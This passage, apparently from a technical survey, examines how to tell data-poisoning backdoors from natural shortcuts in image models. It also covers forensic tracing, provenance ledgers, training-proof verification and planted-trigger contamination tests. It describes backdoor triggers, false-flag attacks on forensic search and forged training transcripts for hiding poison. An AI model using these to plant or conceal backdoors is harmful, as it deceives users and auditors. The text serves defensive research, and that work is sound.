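In a linear model, a related calculation can divide the prediction exactly. Bacha and George give an example with two input numbers. Suppose the first describes the animal's shape and the second the stamp, and only one training example has a nonzero second number. If a test input's first number is zero, the calculation assigns the entire prediction to the second number of that training example. For neural networks the heat maps are approximate, so Bacha and George checked them on CIFAR-10. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in a training image's heat map, replaced the rest with the average color, and took one training step on the altered image. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, it rose by 0.083.

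Their main demonstration closely resembles the stamped-deer attack. They put a red square in the corner of sheep photographs, left the labels correct, and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network came to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the important parts of a test image, highlighted the sheep. It could not have shown the real cause, because the square was missing from that image. The influence scores identified training photographs of sheep with the square, and the heat maps highlighted the square.

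The method works equally well on unaltered data. When a classifier trained on ordinary photographs called a sheep a dog, the method traced the error to two training photographs, one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together. In the second photograph, the heat map marked the dog. The method therefore gives the same kind of answer for a planted square and for an accidental resemblance, and the reader of the heat map has to decide which one caused the error.

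The reader also has to recognize the shortcut, which was easy here because Bacha and George knew about the square and it was bright red. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes shortcuts in medical images that are much harder to spot, such as a slight change in color or brightness from one scanner to another. Such a change is spread across the whole image, so a heat map has no specific region to outline. Someone who does not already suspect the scanner could look at the right training images and see nothing wrong.

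Medical data also provides natural subsets with serious consequences. In photographs of skin lesions, band-aids appear mostly beside benign ones, so a model can learn that a band-aid means no cancer. Pahde and colleagues describe a procedure for finding and correcting such shortcuts that keeps people involved throughout. It starts from methods that pick out unusual explanations of predictions, or unusual features inside the model. Developers and medical experts inspect the examples behind each one and decide whether the feature belongs to the diagnosis. If it doesn't, the procedure searches for more images that contain it:

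1. Take a few images with the artifact and some without it.
2. Find the direction h in the learned representations that goes with the artifact.
3. Score every other image by hᵀa(x), where a(x) is its representation.
4. Have a person check the highest-scoring images and correct the list, then fit h again.

This saves much labelling, but the first judgment remains difficult. A scanner watermark is plainly irrelevant, but a mark a dermatologist drew on the skin has medical meaning, even though it does not cause the disease. Inside the model, color patterns that indicate a lesion can be mixed up with ordinary differences in skin tone. Pahde and colleagues also mention methods that split the representations into directions without labels, but someone still has to look through the directions, and the artifact may not match any of them.

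The experts judge whether a feature is medically relevant. If an attacker had pasted band-aids onto pictures of benign lesions, the experts would see the same kind of group and still conclude that band-aids have nothing to do with the diagnosis. They might notice signs of editing if the work was careless, but the procedure doesn't require them to check for any.

### Signals that poison and natural shortcuts share

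One reason to expect this overlap is that a small amount of poison works only if many examples share a pattern and together push the model toward the same answer. Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard around this idea and tested it by weakening five attacks in steps while keeping the amount of poison fixed. The weakest versions succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the strongest 70% to 100%. As the attacks grew stronger, the poison moved farther from the clean data on TraceGuard's measures.

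As with spectral signatures, a strong natural shortcut should therefore stand out, since a model learns to rely on band-aids or camera stamps only if enough examples push it in the same direction. Li and colleagues varied only the strength of planted attacks, so this is an inference from the argument.

Xiang and colleagues use a signal that looks more specific. They estimate the trigger, subtract it from each suspicious training image, and run the same network again. The prediction should change to the true class if the image was poisoned and stay the same if it was clean. Removing the images that failed this test and retraining reduced the attack success rate to 4.9% or less in all 36 cases (18 attacks, each on two networks).

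In the wildlife data, erasing the stamp would sort the 250 photographs much as exclusionary reclassification does, exposing wrong labels but not who added the stamp. It can even make an unpoisoned photograph look poisoned. If a picture taken at night is so dark that the model recognizes the deer only by the stamp, erasing the stamp changes the prediction.

### What it costs to delete a natural subset

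The usual check after deleting suspicious data is test accuracy, which can easily miss the loss of a natural subset. Suppose the wildlife test set has 1,000 photographs of each animal, and 50 of the deer photographs show deer at night. If deleting the trail camera's pictures lowers accuracy on those 50 from 80% to 20%, the model makes 30 more mistakes. Accuracy on deer falls by three percentage points and overall accuracy by 0.3. Xiang and colleagues' six wide networks, all trained on clean CIFAR-10, ranged from 91.3% to 92.3% accuracy, so a drop of 0.3 points would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between training runs.

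The defender can see the damage only by measuring accuracy on the small group separately, as Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did. This requires knowing which group to measure, which is hard if the deleted data was the only record of it.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the deleted examples were clean, either. In tests with the Shadowcast attack, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had found. The attack stopped working, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 90.2% to 69.7%. Poisoned examples can evidently support a model's normal performance as well as the attack. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 20-point difference is large.

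Deleting clean data can also make an attack stronger. ToxicTextCLIP, another attack in the same tests, succeeded 81% of the time before any filtering. Removing the poison that TraceGuard had detected lowered the rate only to 79%, because the missed examples were enough to sustain the attack. When Li and colleagues also removed the clean examples that TraceGuard had flagged, the rate rose to 92%. Removing an equal number of random clean examples, with all the poison left in, gave 94%. These results also come from single runs, and they don't establish why the rate rose. Clean examples may dilute the poison, so that removing them gives it more weight.

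The same could happen with a shortcut. Suppose ten of the 5,000 fox photographs also carry the camera's stamp. Only these ten teach the model not to predict "deer" from the stamp, but they are also a small, unusual group within the fox class. A detector that searches class by class might remove them and strengthen the shortcut.

Rebalancing keeps the photographs and weakens the correlation between the stamp and the deer label. In the wildlife data, 5% of the deer photographs have the stamp. For the stamp to carry no information about the animal, 5% of every other class must have it too, which means 250 photographs in each of nine classes, or 2,250 in all. The defender can paste the stamp onto existing photographs. Stamping fewer of them helps less. With 250 stamped photographs spread over the other nine classes, half of all stamped photographs would still be deer, five times the share of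 deer in the whole dataset. The pasted stamps must also look like the real ones, or the model may learn to tell them apart.

A third option is to hide the stamp. This works if the stamp sits in an empty corner, but Pahde and colleagues point out that an artifact can overlap with the part of the image that matters. A dark rectangle over every stamp could also become a new shortcut. The effect of each option depends on how the 250 photographs came about.

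| Response | Trail camera | Stamped-deer attack | Relabelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the photographs | Loses the deer at night | Loses 250 ordinary deer | Removes the wrong labels |
| Paste the stamp onto other animals | Keeps the deer at night | Keeps 250 ordinary deer | Leaves the wrong labels |
| Hide the stamp | Keeps the deer at night | Keeps 250 ordinary deer | Leaves the wrong labels |

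The best repair is the same in the first two columns. It depends on whether the labels are right, which a person can check by looking at the 250 photographs. If they show deer, deletion is the most wasteful of the three repairs. If they show horses and foxes, correcting the labels is better than deleting the pictures, and it also provides 250 stamped photographs of other animals. The table assumes that the attacker only added the stamp to the pictures. If the attacker also distorted the deer to make them harder to recognize, those pictures are less useful and may be worth deleting.

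None of this helps with a natural trigger that has no identifiable group of examples behind it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports retraining a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with natural triggers, which the paper's own search method produced during training. Training against patches cut the success rate of patch triggers from 95% to 27% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 93% to 91%. The success rate of triggers that change the style of the whole picture, as a photo filter does, fell only from 48% to 36%. Training against style changes eliminated the filter triggers but left patch triggers with a success rate of 82%. A defender who retrains this way can keep the whole training set but has to choose which kinds of trigger to train against.

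## Investigations after an incident and what provenance audits can establish

An investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong, such as a wildlife model reporting a deer when the photograph shows a horse. The organization can rebalance its data or retrain the model without knowing who supplied the training photographs, but it needs to know this before it drops a contributor, closes a security hole or calls the police.

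### From one wrong answer to a group of examples

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) begin with one wrong answer, as influence methods do, but they judge training examples in groups. They reason that poison works through numbers, so the effect of any single example is small and hard to measure. The investigator needs the model, its training data, the misclassified input and the wrong label. The search then runs as follows:

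1. For each training example, compute how the network's last layer would have to change to make the network completely undecided about that example, with the same probability for every label.
2. Split the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the network until it is undecided about that cluster but still fits the rest of the training data. This approximates a network that never trained on the cluster.
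4. Test the copy on the original wrong answer. If its loss on that answer is no higher than before, clear the cluster as innocent.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters can be split off and cleared.

In one test, a yellow square added to 10% of CIFAR-10 training images made the network give the attacker's label. The average loss on that label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), and unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). Removing clean examples makes the attacker's label more likely because poisoned examples then make up a larger share of what the network still fits.

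The table gives precision and recall, averaged over 1,000 wrong answers per row.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, dirty-label | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Yellow square, dirty-label | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Optimized trigger, dirty-label | Faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Real eyeglasses, dirty-label | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, clean-label | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
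| Bullseye Polytope, clean-label | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew, clean-label | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew, clean-label | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Malware files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Other tools did much worse on the harder attacks. Spectral signatures had 43.2% precision and 67.4% recall against the eyeglasses, and 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall against the malware backdoor. Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% even against the yellow square on CIFAR-10.

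Shan and colleagues demand high precision because the result may identify the people responsible for an attack, so a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Even at 99.5% precision, on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 poisoned images, their method returned about 4,945 of the poisoned images along with 25 innocent ones.

The poison the search missed seems to have mattered little. When Shan and colleagues removed only the eyeglass photographs it had overlooked, the attack success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed an equal number of random poisoned photographs. The high recall on Witches' Brew is harder to interpret. In the Δ-Influence experiments, about a fifth of the planted images were enough to cause the effect, but this search returned nearly all the planted images in its own test. The attacks may have had different settings. The clustering may also have grouped poison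 that had no effect with poison that did, because the network processes the two similarly. In that case, an example's inclusion on the final list would show that it belongs to the responsible group, but not that it contributed to the attack.

### What the search would return for a trail camera

If the model has learned the trail camera's stamp as a shortcut, the same search should lead to that camera's 250 photographs. The model would still classify the stamped horse as a deer after unlearning ordinary photographs of deer and foxes, but not after unlearning the camera's photographs.

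No step checks whether a suspect photograph has the right label, since steps 1 and 3 replace that label with an equal probability for every class. The theory behind the method doesn't depend on intent either. Shan and colleagues model the training data as a mixture of a benign and a poisoned distribution, and prove that if removing a group doesn't raise the loss on poisoned test inputs, the remaining data contain at least as large a share of poison as before. The same proof would work for a mixture of any two sources.

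Shan and colleagues offer a way to recognize errors that poison did not cause. If unlearning either of the first two clusters weakens the wrong answer, neither can be cleared, so the investigator stops and treats the error as not caused by poison. They tried this on ordinary mistakes and on four kinds of evasion attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model trained on clean data, and the check was right every time. But those errors depend on the model as a whole, not on a compact group of examples like the one behind the trail camera's shortcut. They didn't test a natural subset, and the check would probably misclassify the trail camera's error as poisoning.

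They also warn of a "false flag", in which an attacker crafts an error that leads the search to an innocent supplier. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to solve a harder optimization problem. A natural shortcut could make it easy, even for an attacker who has never touched the training data. Anyone who notices that the camera's stamp makes the model answer "deer" can paste the stamp onto a horse, and the search will then lead to the volunteer.

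For these reasons, Shan and colleagues say that nobody can assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from, and that a person should confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

### Judging data by source

Records of origin can also help filter training data before an incident. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group examples by a recorded feature, such as their source device, user account or firmware version. They train the model with and without each group and discard any group whose removal improves performance on trusted data. This takes far less retraining than testing every example separately, and it makes the effect of poison easier to see because a compromised device usually contributes many bad examples.

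A second version works without trusted data by splitting each source's examples evenly between a training set and an evaluation set. When it tests a source, it leaves that source out of both sets, because otherwise the source's own poisoned examples would be used to evaluate it. Baracaldo and colleagues show this with 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones. When they removed the poison only from the training set, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the filter would have kept the poison. When they removed it from both sets, accuracy rose to 93%.

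The main experiments used the version with trusted data, and each device was either entirely honest or entirely compromised. The table gives accuracy on a synthetic two-class problem with 50 examples per device.

| Compromised devices | No defense | Source filter | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
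| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The filter helped a lot in the middle rows, but at 10% it did worse than no defense. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that a false positive can do great damage here because each one discards everything an honest device has contributed.

They also assume an attacker who wants to make the model inaccurate overall. A backdoor barely changes ordinary accuracy, so the filter could easily keep the data that created it. They say other performance measures could replace accuracy. An investigator could use the share of stamped horses that the model labels "deer". The filter would then discard whichever source had supplied the stamp. If one volunteer uploaded all 250 photographs, it would discard that volunteer's data, whether the volunteer or the camera had added the stamp.

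Other records can distinguish these histories. In the table, the dishonest contributor stamps deer photographs before uploading them, while the intruder breaks into the project's server and stamps deer photographs that many people have uploaded.

| Record | Trail camera | Dishonest contributor | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that uploaded the photographs | One | One | Many |
| Uploaded file and file used in training | Same | Same | Different |
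| Original on the camera's memory card | Stamped | Unstamped | Unstamped |

The investigator can tell the trail camera from the dishonest contributor only by checking the original file on the memory card. In the intruder's case, grouping files by account would scatter the poison among honest contributors, while grouping them by when they were last changed might bring it together. So the investigator needs some idea of how the attack happened before choosing how to group the data. Baracaldo and colleagues likewise require a feature that indicates how the poison clusters.

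An unstamped original doesn't prove an attack either, because many people export pictures with software that can print the date on them. A volunteer who turned on that option would leave the same records as the dishonest contributor.

### What the official guidance asks for

These comparisons are possible only if someone kept the records. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published advice on keeping such records with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

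*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and even a permanent crop or resize becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. Before each training run, the organization verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database. With such a ledger, an intruder could not stamp a mark on uploaded photographs unnoticed without also obtaining a signing key.

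The agencies also recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. Hashes matter most for large web datasets, many of which are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of those addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain can replace its pictures. According to the agencies, buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and for one large dataset as little as $60. If the curator published a hash for every picture, users can detect and discard replacements. A picture also fails this check if the site has only recompressed it, so a mismatch shows that the picture changed but not why.

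A ledger can't show what happened before its first entry. If the dishonest contributor stamps the deer images at home, the ledger will only preserve the stamped files. Content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a media file, can trace it further back, to the camera or editing software. The agencies point out that credentials give context about a file's authenticity but don't establish that its content is true.

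Their advice on telling an attack from an innocent change is much weaker. For models already in use, they suggest that gradual changes more likely come from drift, the natural movement of data over time, and abrupt ones from an attacker. But the volunteer's memory card arrives in a single upload, so its innocent effect on the next model would be abrupt. An attacker could also send five stamped deer a week, gradually reaching 250 in less than a year.

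The guidance also treats statistical bias and poisoning as separate risks. It recommends more representative data for bias, and finding and removing statistically unusual examples for poisoning. An organization that doesn't know which problem it has can't tell which remedy to use, and removing unusual examples can delete legitimate ones, such as images of water birds on land.

### Proving which data trained a model

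Even a perfect ledger doesn't prove that a company trained its model on the recorded data, because the company could show auditors one dataset and train on another. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a log of the training run that lets a model's owner prove that they did the work of training it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) adapt the idea to verify which data the owner used.

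The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can rerun the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result matches the later one, but rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues therefore add two checks that need less compute.

Under the first safeguard, the trainer hashes every example and combines the hashes with a number it chooses to produce a seed. The seed fixes both the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example produces an entirely different order, so the trainer can't swap the data afterwards and keep the old checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a similar safeguard, in which the trainer commits to the training batches before the run starts.

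The second check uses the fact that a language model fits the examples it has just trained on unusually well. If the transcript is true, this brief advantage appears for each part of the data at the checkpoint just after the model trained on it. A verifier who tests 1% of the examples can run both checks with about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, retraining a segment revealed undeclared computer code equal to 5% of that segment's data. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't catch small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The 250 stamped photographs are only 0.5% of the wildlife data.

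These proofs guard against a trainer who lies, so more sensitive checks wouldn't solve the main problem. In the stamped-deer attack, the trainer has no reason to lie and probably doesn't know about the poison. The transcript accurately lists all 250 photographs, so the proof succeeds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

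Confidentiality is another obstacle. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the trainer must disclose data, weights and code to the verifier. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement without revealing the information behind it, may eventually remove this requirement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer publishes commitments that fix the data and weights without revealing them, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data. In principle they could ask how many training photographs are missing from a signed ledger, which would show whether the ledger is complete but not who took the photographs.

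### Forged training records

A dishonest trainer can try to forge the transcript by keeping the real checkpoints but replacing some of the batches, the small groups of examples processed together during training. The replacements would have changed the parameters in almost the same way. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could use a forged transcript to deny having trained on a particular example. An insider who had poisoned a model could use one to hide the 250 photographs.

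Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether a verifier would notice a forged training step. Rerunning an honest step rarely gives exactly the same parameters, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding error. A verifier has to allow for that much error, so a forgery succeeds if its error is no larger.

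Existing forgeries mostly failed this test. Those that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times in the least precise, bfloat16. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was easier, and the best of these forgeries in bfloat16 had errors equal to the honest ones or about ten times as large.

The stamped photographs are close to that easier case. With 250 of them among 50,000 and batches of 100, one appears in every two batches on average. But the forger has to replace every appearance, and Suliman and colleagues found that examples with a high loss are the hardest to replace. The stamped photographs would have a high loss early in training, before the network has learned them, so those appearances would probably reveal the forgery.

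The verifier also has to choose how much error to allow. When honest training of a small network on handwritten digits was rerun, the error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same model of graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on another. With settings that made reruns on the same card exact, a different card gave errors of about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who allows only 10⁻⁸ may reject an honest trainer who used other hardware, but allowing much more makes forgery easier. A failed check isn't proof of fraud unless the verifier has measured the error of honest reruns on the trainer's hardware.

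### Planted triggers with known odds

None of these methods guarantees a limit on how often it will accuse someone innocent. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a language model has trained on the questions of a public test, which would inflate its score. It can give the exact probability of flagging an innocent model because the test's creators plant the triggers themselves. Before publishing the test, they add questions that contain odd phrases, such as an instruction to trust one's intuition. For each phrase, they draw one answer at random and mark it as correct on every question with that phrase.

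A model that trained on the test learns to give the drawn answers. A model that didn't may still prefer some answer when it meets a phrase, but its preference can't depend on a draw it has no information about. With K possible answers, the preference matches the draw with probability 1/K. If there are B phrases, each with its own independent draw, the chance of at least τ matches is

Σ (from i = τ to B) C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i),

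where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B.

With one phrase and ten answers, an innocent model matches 10% of the time, far too often for an accusation. With eight phrases, the chance of seven or more matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.4 million. Cheng and colleagues trained five models on a test prepared in this way. Four matched all eight draws and the fifth matched seven, while no untrained version matched more than one.

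An investigator who finds the camera stamp can't do this calculation, because nobody drew "deer" at random for it. The investigator would need to know how often unpoisoned collections contain such a batch, which is the same number missing from the odds form of the argument. One animal in ten is a deer, so if each of the 250 stamps had landed on a random photograph, the chance that all of them landed on deer would be 0.1²⁵⁰, or 10⁻²⁵⁰. That figure rules out only random stamping, and a camera beside a salt lick easily produces the same pattern without any poisoning.

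The investigator also chose the stamp after looking at the data. A large collection contains thousands of marks, borders and backgrounds, and some will appear mostly with one label for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Cheng and colleagues fix their phrases and answers before any model can train on them, so they can't pick out a striking coincidence afterwards. This requirement also means they can't apply the method to tests that are already public.

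Even a one-in-a-million result is no evidence of motive. Cheng and colleagues note that models more often train on test questions by accident, because the questions were somewhere in a large collection of web pages. The calculation limits the chance that a developer is falsely accused of training on the test, but a developer who did so by accident could still be falsely accused of cheating.

### Five claims an audit can make

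An auditor can prove one claim but mistakenly report a different one. The table separates five claims an auditor might make about the 250 photographs.

| Claim | Evidence required | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| These examples carry the pattern | A search of the whole training set, with people checking the results | The auditor searches only the suspicious class, or the pattern is too faint to recognize |
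| Removing them removes the behavior | Several retrainings from scratch without them, compared with removing random groups of the same size | The auditor relies on a single run or on approximate unlearning |
| They came from this source | Records that someone signed at collection or upload | The record names an account or web address that somebody else controlled |
| Someone altered them after collection | The original files, or hashes from before the change | Nobody kept an early copy, or ordinary processing explains the difference |
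| Someone meant harm | Evidence about people, such as messages, access logs or repeated attempts | The auditor infers a motive from the effect |

The first claim needs a search of all ten animal classes. An auditor who looks only at deer and finds 250 stamps may miss stamped foxes from the same camera, which would be evidence in the volunteer's favor. The search finds nothing if the attack keeps the trigger out of the training data, as FLIP and the hidden-trigger attack do.

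For the second, suppose the model labels 40% of new stamped horses "deer". The rate averages 2% after five retrainings without the 250 photographs, and stays near 40% after five without 250 random deer photographs. That would be good evidence that the group causes the behavior. Testing only the horse that started the investigation would give much weaker evidence, as would fine-tuning a copy of the model to forget the group. *Poison Forensics* uses fine-tuning because it has to test many clusters, but an auditor with one final group can usually retrain.

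The third claim concerns who controlled a source as well as its name. Baracaldo and colleagues accept that an account might be hacked, though they think the record of which account posted something is generally accurate. An expired domain shows the problem more clearly, because a stranger can buy it and the address in the record stays the same. Data may also pass through several collectors, labelers and brokers, and a record that starts with the last of them doesn't identify the earlier ones.

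The fourth and fifth claims don't imply each other. The volunteer whose software printed dates on exported pictures altered the files but meant no harm. An attacker could deliberately place a camera at a salt lick, upload its pictures unedited and correctly labelled, and wait for the model to learn the stamp. Every record would match those of the trail camera that was placed without malice, because the pictures would be just as genuine.

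To show harm, the auditor must examine what people did. An attacker gains nothing from a trigger until someone uses it, so the released model's logs may help. If images of stamped horses start appearing there soon after release, somebody is probably exploiting the stamp. That person may only have noticed a natural shortcut, so the auditor still needs a link between whoever sent the horse images and whoever supplied the deer images, such as a shared account or device, or messages between them. A second batch with a different mark, sent from the same device under a new name, would also be hard to explain innocently.

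In the wildlife case, the auditor might report that the 250 photographs carry the stamp, the shortcut disappears without them, one account uploaded them, and the files haven't changed since. If nobody can produce the memory card, the auditor can't say whether the camera added the stamp and has no grounds to accuse the volunteer.
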